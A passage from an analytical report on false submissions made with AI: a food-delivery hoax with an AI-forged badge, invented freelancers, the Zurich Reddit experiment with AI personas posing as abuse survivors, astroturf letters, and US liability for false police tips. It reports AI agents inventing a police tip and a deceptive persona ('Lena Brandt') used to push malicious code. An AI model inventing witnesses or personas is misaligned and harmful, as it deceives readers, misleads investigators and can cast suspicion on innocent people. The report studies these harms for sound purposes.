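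Newton then asked for proof of identity, and the sender supplied a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name covered. It looked plausible to Newton. He uploaded it to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, only after other doubts arose. Gemini can detect SynthID, the watermark that Google puts in images from its AI tools, and the check showed that "most or all" of the image had been edited or generated with Google AI. A real employee might have used such a tool just to hide his name, although "most or all" makes that unlikely. Uber later ruled out that explanation by confirming that Uber Eats badges don't exist. Gemini also produced an assessment of the badge's misaligned lettering for The Verge, but a model's assessment of a picture deserves much less weight than the watermark.

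The next morning the sender produced an 18-page technical paper, marked "Confidential" and supposedly written inside Uber. Newton admits that it fooled him at first, because it was full of formulas and charts and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. The better clue was that the paper supported every accusation in the post, even those unrelated to its subject, and proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that such companies write narrow reports on single experiments and don't write down plans to exploit people.

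The paper came from the same sender as the post, so it would not have been independent support even if it had been convincing. Newton says he would once have trusted it anyway, because hardly anyone would have spent so long on a forgery just to fool a reporter. That assumption was sensible until AI made such documents quick to produce.

Newton asked the sender for a colleague who could help him understand the paper, and the sender replied "Not really". When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the sender wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. Neither refusal proves much on its own, because many real whistleblowers would also refuse. Newton still had the paper and published it, so other people could examine it.

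The checks discredited the sender's claim to be an insider, but they didn't establish that no delivery company has ever scored its drivers this way. Uber and DoorDash deny it, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. The sender's motive is also unclear. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a reporter for Hard Reset who also messaged the sender and concluded that the sender meant to defame Uber Eats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that he assumed it was a prank.

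As far as anyone knows, a person ran this hoax and used AI to make the materials. That helped Newton, because the sender's own writing didn't match the post and he gave up when the questions became inconvenient. An autonomous agent could have written every message in the same style, and instead of answering "Not really" it might have invented a colleague, as Mythos 5 did with Lena Brandt. It could also have held the same conversation with hundreds of reporters. But an agent leaves a transcript with its operator, and some models will admit to being an AI if asked. A reporter can easily ask, though a denial isn't evidence that the sender is human.

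### Invented experts and freelance writers

Newsrooms had already faced the same problem with people who offered them articles and quotes. The best-documented case is Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance journalist. In April 2025, Business Insider published two personal essays under that name, including one about having a first child at 45. In May, Wired published a feature under the same name about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft.

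Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine Dispatch, received a pitch from Blanchard about Gravemont, an old mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find no sign that the town existed and alerted Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. In August, Press Gazette reported that at least six publications had taken down Blanchard's articles.

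Wired described its own mistake in *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025). Its editors became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details its payment system required and asked to be paid by PayPal or cheque instead. Two AI detectors rated the article as probably human. The editors concluded that it was fabricated after they researched the story's details and corresponded further with the writer. Wired acknowledged that the article hadn't gone through a proper fact-check before publication.

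An editor can easily check that a town exists, but nobody at Business Insider could have looked up how it feels to become a mother at 45. An editor could have asked for evidence that the author existed and had a child, though that is awkward to ask of an honest contributor. In September, the Washington Post reported that Business Insider had removed 40 essays with suspect bylines.

A reporter on a deadline who posts a request for a psychologist may receive polished answers by email from an invented one. Press Gazette reported in 2025 that it could not verify the existence of Barbara Santini, a supposed Oxford-educated psychologist whom many British newspapers and magazines had quoted. A reporter can quickly check a professional register or ask the university, neither of which relies on the supposed expert's own word.

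Another good method is to contact people quoted in the writer's published articles. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, did this that November after receiving a promising pitch from a freelancer named Victoria Goldiee. Several of the people she had quoted told him that they had never spoken to her. He also reached her by phone, which showed that there was a person behind the byline but not that the interviews were real.

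### What stricter checks cost honest witnesses

The obvious objection to these checks is that they will drive away people who have something true to say and good reason to be afraid. Someone who saw a gang killing may not want to give the police their name. Newton's hoaxer made the same argument, as an honest source could have, when he complained that other news organisations wanted more personal information than he was "willing to risk".

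The losses could easily outweigh the gains. If the tip line with 20 fabrications among 1,000 submissions demanded identity documents, and this kept out all 20 but also put off 5 per cent of the honest senders, the police would lose 49 honest tips to get rid of 20 false ones. The people put off would also tend to be those with the most to fear, who may know the most.

The best reply is to match the check to the decision, as in the table above. An anonymous message can be enough to send an officer to look at a car. The recipient asks for more only when the next action could hurt someone. This works well when a tip leads to other evidence. If everything depends on the witness's word, this only postpones the hard question of identity, and the witness may disappear when asked to answer it.

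Anonymous two-way channels let recipients ask follow-up questions. Newsrooms use SecureDrop, which gives a source a random code name. The source can use it later to read and answer the reporter's questions, without supplying a name or an email address. Many Crime Stoppers programmes, which take anonymous tips for the police, use a tip number and a password in a similar way. With such a channel, the Philadelphia police could have asked the sender which description it meant.

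The code name shows only that the same party has come back, and an AI agent can store a password as well as a person can. A frightened witness who sends one message from a borrowed phone may never return to look for a reply, so staff should not treat silence as a sign of fabrication.

Sometimes a lawyer or union official can meet the witness, check their documents and tell the recipient that the witness is a real employee without naming them. This restores some accountability, because the intermediary has a reputation to lose. But it takes time and sometimes money, and the recipient has to check that the intermediary exists.

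### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to let people show they are human without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out a general design in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by meeting them or examining an official document. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, does this by scanning irises. The person then keeps the credential on their phone.

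When a website requires proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates an identifier that stays the same on that website but is different on every other. The website can then limit each person to one account and block anyone it has banned, without receiving their name. If the system works as designed, websites can't combine their records to track a person across sites, even with the issuer's help.

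This could be quite useful for a site like GitHub. An agent would have needed a credential to open an account as miraholt31, and if it had borrowed one, it would have needed another to pose as Lena Brandt too. The limit would also make withheld details harder to guess, because sending 200 guesses would require 200 credentials.

The proof shows that a human once obtained the credential and that whoever is using the account now has access to it. It doesn't show that the same human is using the account, since people can sell, lend or steal credentials. Adler and colleagues also expect people to let AI assistants act on their behalf. That is fine for a witness who needs help with a form, but it means a valid credential may accompany text that no human has read.

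Checking that a submitter is human doesn't establish that the person saw anything. The food-delivery hoaxer would have passed such a check if he was one person with a phone. So would anyone who asks a chatbot to review a hotel where they have never stayed.

Requiring such a credential on a murder tip line would also be a mistake at present. Few people have one, and a witness who is afraid to give a name is unlikely to have their iris scanned to get one, however good the cryptography is. A tip line could make credentials optional and give some priority to messages that include one, as long as staff still read the others.

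## Weighing the harm

How much checking is worth doing depends on how much damage invented submissions do. They harm several groups of people, and the evidence for that harm ranges from fairly good to almost none.

| Harm | Who bears it | Observed | Only feared so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost time | Investigators, and callers with real information | Some police time after the Philadelphia tip came to light | Agents flooding a tip line |
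| Suspicion | Anyone who fits an invented description | No known case from an AI agent's tip | A search, an arrest or a public accusation |
| Deception | Readers who believe a persona | More than 1,000 comments on one Reddit forum | Lasting changes in what people believe |
| Polluted records | Agencies, researchers and people whose names appear | Letters that the supposed senders deny writing | A later reader taking an invention for testimony |
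| Lower trust | Genuine witnesses | Readers mistaking real people for AI | Police or courts dismissing true accounts |

### Investigators' time

Tip lines already receive more tips than their staff can comfortably handle. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, in early February 2026. In less than two weeks, the FBI collected more than 13,000 tips and the county sheriff's department took at least 18,000 calls, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Neither agency attributed any of the tips or calls to AI.

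Anushka Patil reported in The New York Times that an anonymous local tip line, which normally gets at most a couple of dozen tips a day, had received more than 1,100 calls about Guthrie. A retired man in Virginia spent an hour on hold with the FBI, hoping to suggest that investigators trace the suspect's jacket and backpack. He hadn't seen anything himself, but someone who had might have been waiting behind him, and a count of staff hours wouldn't include that delay.

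Most tips don't help investigators. They received nearly 40,000 about the 2022 murders of four University of Idaho students, and none had a direct role in the killer's capture. Investigators still have to check tips, because occasionally one solves a case.

Suppose an agent sends 5,000 tips and each takes ten minutes to read, compare with the file, and log. That is about 833 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work for one person. The Guthrie investigation had several hundred people, and 300 of them could process all the tips in under three hours each. The local tip line normally receives that many tips in about seven months.

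The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the true average could be very different. Staff can delete identical messages in bulk, while one tip with a partial number plate might occupy a detective for days. A few specific false tips could therefore take more staff time than thousands of vague ones.

The observed harm is much smaller. A spam filter kept the Philadelphia tip from homicide detectives, so the department lost time only in October, when it searched the website's records and met with Anthropic.

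Police in Calgary, Canada, faced a related problem in July 2026, while hundreds of officers and volunteers searched for a missing 11-year-old boy. On the fifth day, they asked the public to stop making and sharing AI-generated images and videos about him. CP24's *Police ask for flow of AI images, video to stop* reports their warning that such material can "divert investigative resources away from credible leads". The police didn't say how many hours they had lost. The material was circulating online, and nothing in the appeal suggests that AI agents were sending it to the police.

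The Calgary police's examples included a false report that the boy had been found dead. Such a report can hurt a family even if no officer spends any time on it. The Philadelphia police made a similar point about their own false tip, saying that "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (quoted in the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

### Suspicion cast on innocent people

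Casting suspicion on an innocent person is probably the worst thing a false tip could do, and there is no known case of an AI agent doing it. The Philadelphia tip did not describe anyone. People have done it without AI. In April 2013, Reddit users trying to identify the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly singled out a missing student, and his family received abusive messages while they were still searching for him.

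An agent can have this effect without naming anyone. Suppose its tip to the police describes an invented man in his thirties with a grey hatchback. Most city neighbourhoods contain such a man, so an officer who goes looking will probably find one. The match will then seem to confirm the tip, although almost any common description would have matched somebody. If the man was also out that evening and can't prove where he was, the invented tip could make him a suspect.

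### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-documented deception of readers took place between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies and measured persuasion by the share that earned a delta.

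*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how this worked. A program randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the generic method, the language model received only the post. In the personalised method, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked a winner in knockout rounds. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, so these accounts had more supervision than the agent in Philadelphia.

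Many of the replies described invented personal experiences. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The supposed rape victim said he had been 15 and the woman 22. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account: "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand". A third account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

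*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. Of these, 657 (42.9 per cent) claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 991 (64.7 per cent) appealed to experience. An AI model labelled the comments, and the second figure looks too high. One comment that the paper gives as an example of experiential authority defends school detentions, but the printed part contains no claim about the speaker's life.

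| Method | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison is weak evidence because they randomised posts only among the three AI methods. The human figure comes from ordinary comments by people who chose what to answer and how much effort to put in, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers checked that replying quickly didn't explain the difference, but the design didn't make the two groups of comments comparable in other ways.

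The figures also cover only 478 of the draft's 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped those that were later deleted. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts would inflate the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives final totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7 per cent. That is still well above 3 per cent, but about half the rate the draft's figures suggest.

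Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the researchers didn't control for bots and trolls, so some of the AI accounts may have been persuading other AI accounts. Giving a delta also takes little effort, and nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held the new view.

None of the three methods ruled out invented experience, so the results can't show whether posing as a survivor persuaded anybody. Personalised replies did hardly better than generic ones, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of lying to the reader. A reader can also be harmed without awarding a delta, for example by confiding their own abuse to a supposed survivor who doesn't exist.

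According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Alpert and Adams report that it removed 21 of the 34.

### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after finishing it. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint, asked for an apology, and asked the university to advise against publication. The moderators told the forum's users about the study on 26 April.

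The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators also complained that the committee had reviewed arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

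After the complaint, the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university called the risks "minimal" and the insights important enough to publish. It later promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. It also told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started.

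Reddit banned all the accounts, removed their comments and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human. These checks may also harm real survivors of abuse, since many would only write about their experience anonymously.

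The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they would stop using the data.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that people with bad intentions won't announce that they are using AI, so an experiment can measure what such people could achieve only if readers don't know about the AI. They also pointed out that posters on this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that a human had checked every comment for harm.

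The argument for testing covert AI persuasion on unsuspecting people has some merit. If such persuasion is a serious threat, somebody should measure it under realistic conditions. The forum's moderators suggested following OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, but a copy can't show how an unsuspecting person responds, and laboratory volunteers know they are in a study.

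But this argument applies only to hiding that an AI wrote the comments, not to having the AI pose as a rape victim. The researchers could have posted AI arguments without an invented life story and still hidden the AI's role and counted deltas.

The review wasn't very reassuring either. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics. They probably added this because they expected the model to object.

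The extent of the harm is unclear because nobody surveyed the people who had talked to the accounts. The university's description of it as "minimal" was a judgement, as was the reply from Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who told her followers that the users' reactions showed harm. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, said the experiment also harmed the marginalised groups that the AI had misrepresented and the wider research community. The researchers suffered from the reaction too, and one of them wrote of "dozens of death threats", according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025).

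### Letters in residents' names

False submissions also leave records. Reddit removed the Zurich comments, but labeled copies remain in the public dataset that Jaidka and Ahmed used. In a copy collected earlier without the label, for research or to train a language model, the invented survivor might appear to be real, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Public agencies have a more immediate problem. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, when most agenda items get fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform.

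The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. So anywhere from three to 170 of the 172 may never have written. Staff also found several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. Another message thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

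It is well established that a bulk campaign filed letters in the names of residents who denied any knowledge of them, but it is not established that AI wrote the letters. The trade magazine Government Technology published the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but according to the article, it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in the campaign. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran it, said CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their own concerns. That would be legitimate for everyone who agreed to it, even if a machine chose every word.

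The letters' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many residents worried about the cost. But the rules would have passed if two votes had changed, and the agency expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. If the letters decided the vote, they did more harm than all the other false submissions discussed here combined. State lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

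In another campaign involving CiviClick, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that air regulators had received in their names through a different company's campaign.

Faking public comments on a large scale doesn't require a language model. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal US net neutrality rules were fake. Older campaigns tended to repeat the same wording, which was a clue that they were fake. Language models mainly remove that clue, because they can word every letter differently at almost no cost.

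### Trust in genuine witnesses

Every invented witness makes it reasonable to believe real ones a little less. Suppose a detective thinks there is a one in five chance that a red van stood outside a house. In 100 such cases, 20 have a van. Suppose genuine witnesses report a van in 10 of those 20 cases, and mistakenly in 8 of the other 80. Then 10 of their 18 reports are right, or 56 per cent. Now suppose agents add 20 invented reports without regard to the facts, so that 4 happen to be right. Only 14 of the 38 reports are now correct, or 37 per cent. If the detective can't tell the invented reports from the genuine ones, an honest neighbour's report is now about a third less credible.

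That calculation uses invented numbers, and there is much less evidence about what actually happens. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) wrote that if such accounts became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". These worries are sincere, but they aren't measurements. Yan and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect when they ran group discussions in which participants often mistook human teammates for AI after learning that AI teammates were possible. Warning people about invented witnesses may therefore itself make them trust real ones less.

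People with something to hide can exploit this doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation gained support when the report was in text, but mostly not when it was on video. A written tip can be dismissed in the same way. The researchers found no fall in general trust in the media, though, so people can come to doubt one report without doubting all of them.

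A general distrust of anonymous accounts would harm police work. Patil notes that in December 2025 a tip from Reddit helped police find the gunman in the Brown University shooting. An officer who assumed that such posts came from bots might have ignored it.

### Whether the harm so far is small

Judging by what agents have done to police and software projects, the harm is small. The Philadelphia tip was filtered, a maintainer refused the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code, and the State Department hadn't processed any of the visa applications. Police also have long experience discarding useless tips, so they can handle a vague one from Claude. An Idaho police lieutenant told the Associated Press that tips in the student murders ranged from "aliens to bears".

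The objection is that these outcomes might easily have been different. The unexplained spam flag may have been luck, and the fake accounts nearly persuaded Demir, the student who spotted the malicious code. Demir's part was more than luck, since he chose to run the code, but many small projects don't have a second person reading the changes.

Known cases are also a biased sample. The public knows about the Philadelphia tip only because Anthropic reported it. A false tip that worked would look like an ordinary anonymous tip, and if the agent's operator never searched the logs, nobody would count it as an AI incident. The bias is smaller for a wrongful arrest, which attracts lawyers and reporters who might trace the tip, than for a week of a detective's time wasted on a false lead.

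A few dozen cases without serious harm are weak evidence about thousands. Suppose 40 false submissions are known and none did serious harm. If each had independently had a 7 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm in all 40. At a 7 per cent rate, 5,000 submissions would cause serious harm about 350 times. The true rate is probably far lower, but 40 cases are too few to establish that.

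The harm to police work can therefore fairly be called small so far, but that is little reason to assume it will stay small. It is less fair to call the harm small on Reddit, where nothing stopped most of the comments before people read and answered them.

### Data that would decide it

In the most useful experiment, a police department would plant invented tips in its own system, and supervisors would keep a list of them so that none could reach a real case file. If staff discard most of the invented tips for reasons they can state, while passing on genuine ones, vigilance explains the good record. If the spam filter removes most of the invented tips and discards genuine ones at a similar rate, the Philadelphia result was luck.

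Tip lines could also record how long staff spend on each submission and whether it leads them to question anyone. Operators would have to supply the number of live forms their agents have submitted and how many of those contained invented experience. Their counts should include submissions that nobody complained about, since those are missing from the present record.

To measure the harm to deceived readers, researchers could repeat the Zurich comparison with volunteers who agree beforehand that some of what they read may be false. Half would read an argument that includes an invented life story, and the other half would read the same argument without it. The researchers would question both groups afterward and again a month later. They would probably underestimate the effect, because volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users.

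Lost trust in real witnesses is the hardest harm to measure. Researchers could give detectives identical written accounts, vary what they are told about how many tips come from AI, and see which accounts they would follow up. Departments could also compare how often they pursued anonymous tips before and after AI agents became common, although staffing and the mix of crimes will also have changed.

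## Deciding who is liable for the false statement

A false statement can do harm without making anyone liable. A lawyer would identify the statement, find a person or company that can answer for it, and ask what they knew or intended and what loss followed. In the Philadelphia case, the statement is "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and Anthropic can answer for it because it ran the agent. A case would probably fail on the other two points, because no employee seems to have known about the tip until 28 September and the loss was some staff time in October.

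No charge or lawsuit over the tip is publicly known, so applying the law to it involves some guesswork.

### Pennsylvania's law on false reports

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Perjury and Falsification in Official Matters*, a chapter of the state's criminal code, has several offences that might apply.

| Section | What it punishes | Required state of mind | Fit with the tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
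| 4906(a) | Giving police false information | Knowing, with intent to implicate someone | Poor, since the tip identifies nobody |
| 4906(b)(1) | Reporting an offence that didn't happen | Knowing that it didn't | Poor, since the killing was real |
| 4906(b)(2) | Pretending to give police information about an offence | Knowing that one has none | Close, apart from the knowledge |
| 4904(a) | Making a false written statement | Not believing it, with intent to mislead a public servant | Close, apart from the belief and intent |
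| 4911(a)(1) | Making a false entry in a government record | Knowing | Arguable, with the same gap |

Section 4906(b)(2) is the best match. It covers anyone who "pretends to furnish such authorities with information" while knowing they have none, which describes an invented witness well. It doesn't require an innocent suspect or an officer who believed the story. The offence is a third-degree misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, and it goes up one grade if the report diverts police resources during a declared state of emergency.

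A police department can also make a false submission easier to prosecute by including on its form a legally authorised notice that false statements are punishable. Under section 4904(b), the prosecutor then doesn't have to prove an intent to mislead, but still has to prove that somebody made the statement without believing it.

### Why "knowing" is the obstacle

Under Pennsylvania law, people act knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing and of the relevant circumstances. The offence is pretending to have information, and people can't pretend this to the police without knowing that they are telling the police something. Anthropic's staff had probably never heard of the killing, so in one sense they knew they had no information about it. But on the published account, no employee chose the page or read the tip before it went out.

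A prosecutor couldn't charge Claude itself, because Pennsylvania's general definition of a person includes humans, companies and other organisations, but not software. Even if Claude in some sense knew that it had seen nobody, no established rule would let the prosecutor count that knowledge as Anthropic's.

The law attributes knowledge to a company through its people. For an offence like this one, Pennsylvania can convict a corporation only if its board or a senior manager authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Some federal courts make conviction easier by adding together what different employees knew, as one did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but that doesn't help prosecutors when no employee knew any of the relevant facts.

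Anthropic knew about the tip for nine days before telling the police. But Section 4906 punishes giving a false report and imposes no duty to correct one, so the delay doesn't make the original report knowingly false.

The question of what the operator knew gets harder when the operator runs agents on a large scale. Suppose one web page in 1,000 has a police tip form, and an agent visits 10,000 pages at random. The chance that it reaches at least one form is over 99.99 per cent. If the operator also knows that the agent fills in every such form with an invented story, the operator is practically certain that some police force will get a false tip, without knowing which force or when.

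The law professor Kenneth Simons examined this kind of case in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Someone who starts a big enough construction project can be nearly certain that a worker will die, but the law doesn't normally treat that person as knowingly killing anyone. By analogy, the operator looks reckless. The analogy is imperfect because an invented tip, unlike a building, is useful to nobody. A prosecutor would have a better case against an operator who had already seen a false tip in the logs and restarted the agent with the same instructions.

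### When the operator orders the false tip

If the operator tells the agent, "Write to the police that you saw my neighbour's van outside the house", and nobody saw a van, it is easy to decide who is liable. The operator knows there was no sighting and intends to implicate the neighbour. That conduct fits section 4906(a), even though the agent chose the words. The offence is a misdemeanour of the second degree, with a maximum sentence of two years.

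Vaguer instructions are harder to judge. "Get the police interested in my neighbour" could mean "invent something" or "tell them what I saw last week", so the prosecutor would need the transcript and probably other evidence about the operator. If the honest witness reads the draft, notices the grey jacket her agent added and sends it anyway, she knows that part of her statement is false. Sending it unread is careless, which isn't enough for this offence.

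The Lena Brandt persona is a false statement that no human ordered. In *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI describes it as the first time it had seen such severe deception aimed at a real person "unprompted, in the real world". AISI also said it knew of no real-world harm, so a claimant would have trouble proving loss as well as the defendant's state of mind.

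### Tips to federal agencies

The main federal law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers statements in any matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the US government. The statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing a decision, and the person must make it "knowingly and willfully". The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

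The Supreme Court applied this law to false crime reports in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984). A man whose wife had left him told the FBI that she had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. The two agencies spent more than 250 hours investigating his stories. The Court held that a criminal investigation is a matter within an agency's jurisdiction, so a false tip to the FBI in the Guthrie case could be a federal crime.

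A false tip to the Philadelphia police ordinarily wouldn't fall under the federal law on false statements, because a city's homicide investigation is not a federal matter. But courts have applied the law to statements made to state or local bodies when a federal agency had authority over the matter, such as a programme that it funds and supervises. The law might also cover a false tip to a joint investigation with the FBI.

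The visa forms that Anthropic's agents submitted went to a federal agency, so they meet the jurisdiction requirement, which the tip does not. The knowledge requirement is still an obstacle, and "willfully" makes it stricter because the government generally has to show that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A mostly blank form also might not be material.

Federal law, at least, doesn't excuse deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. An operator who suspects that an agent is lying to federal agencies and switches off its logs to avoid finding out could meet that test. Keeping the logs but not getting round to reading them probably wouldn't be enough.

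### Software as its user's instrument

The law usually treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This holds even if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf, so an AI agent, being a tool, is not a legal agent.

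Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

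Moffatt won against Air Canada on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the airline failed to take reasonable care and that he lost money by relying on its answer. He didn't have to show that anybody there knew the answer was false. Treating software as a tool makes the operator responsible for sending a message, but it doesn't establish that anyone knew the message was false. When a crime requires that knowledge, prosecutors still have to prove that a person had it.

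One answer is to look at whoever built or configured the program. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made contracts at absurd prices, and Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew to decide what a party knew. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so the programmer could have worked out what they would do. The trial judge had suggested that the answer might differ for an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. A language model asked to make up tasks for random pages is much closer to that kind of AI.

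*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts stop looking for intentions inside the software and instead hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This works well for compensation but is less attractive for crimes. Convicting someone means judging that they did something blameworthy, and an employee who left a needed sentence out of a test prompt hasn't lied to the police.

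### What remains when intent is missing

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Section 4906 requires knowledge, so recklessness is not enough there, but it can support some civil claims. Deceit, the civil claim for fraud, generally covers people who make a statement without caring whether it is true. The claimant must also have relied on the statement and suffered a loss. The Philadelphia police did neither, because the tip went to spam.

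Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, as long as the defendant owed the claimant a duty and caused a loss that the law recognises. A claimant could argue that an operator who picks live pages at random should expect to reach a police form eventually. Anthropic could answer that most web forms are harmless and that it had no similar earlier case to learn from. According to Fortune, the police demanded that companies take "all appropriate steps necessary" to keep false information from reaching law enforcement, which is a higher standard than negligence law sets.

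Anthropic has since said that it is modifying its training. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, claimants generally can't use later improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. Most states have a similar rule.

Even a clearly negligent operator might owe the police nothing. US courts often refuse to let a city recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule to an Arizona city that had evacuated residents after a train carrying liquefied gas derailed. The cost of detectives' time seems similar to the cost of firefighters' and police officers' time in that case, so a city probably needs a statute that lets it recover the money.

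If police arrested a man because of an invented description, his loss would be more serious, but he would have difficulty proving that the operator caused it. The operator would argue that the police decided to arrest him and should have checked the description first. A court might accept that argument or divide the blame between the operator and the police.

Product liability is a claim against whoever makes or sells a defective product, and it often doesn't require proof of carelessness. It matters most when the operator is a small business with little money and a large company developed the model. US courts haven't settled whether a language model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot and a boy's suicide, a federal judge let product claims go ahead in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on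 the question. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't cover a week of wasted police work.

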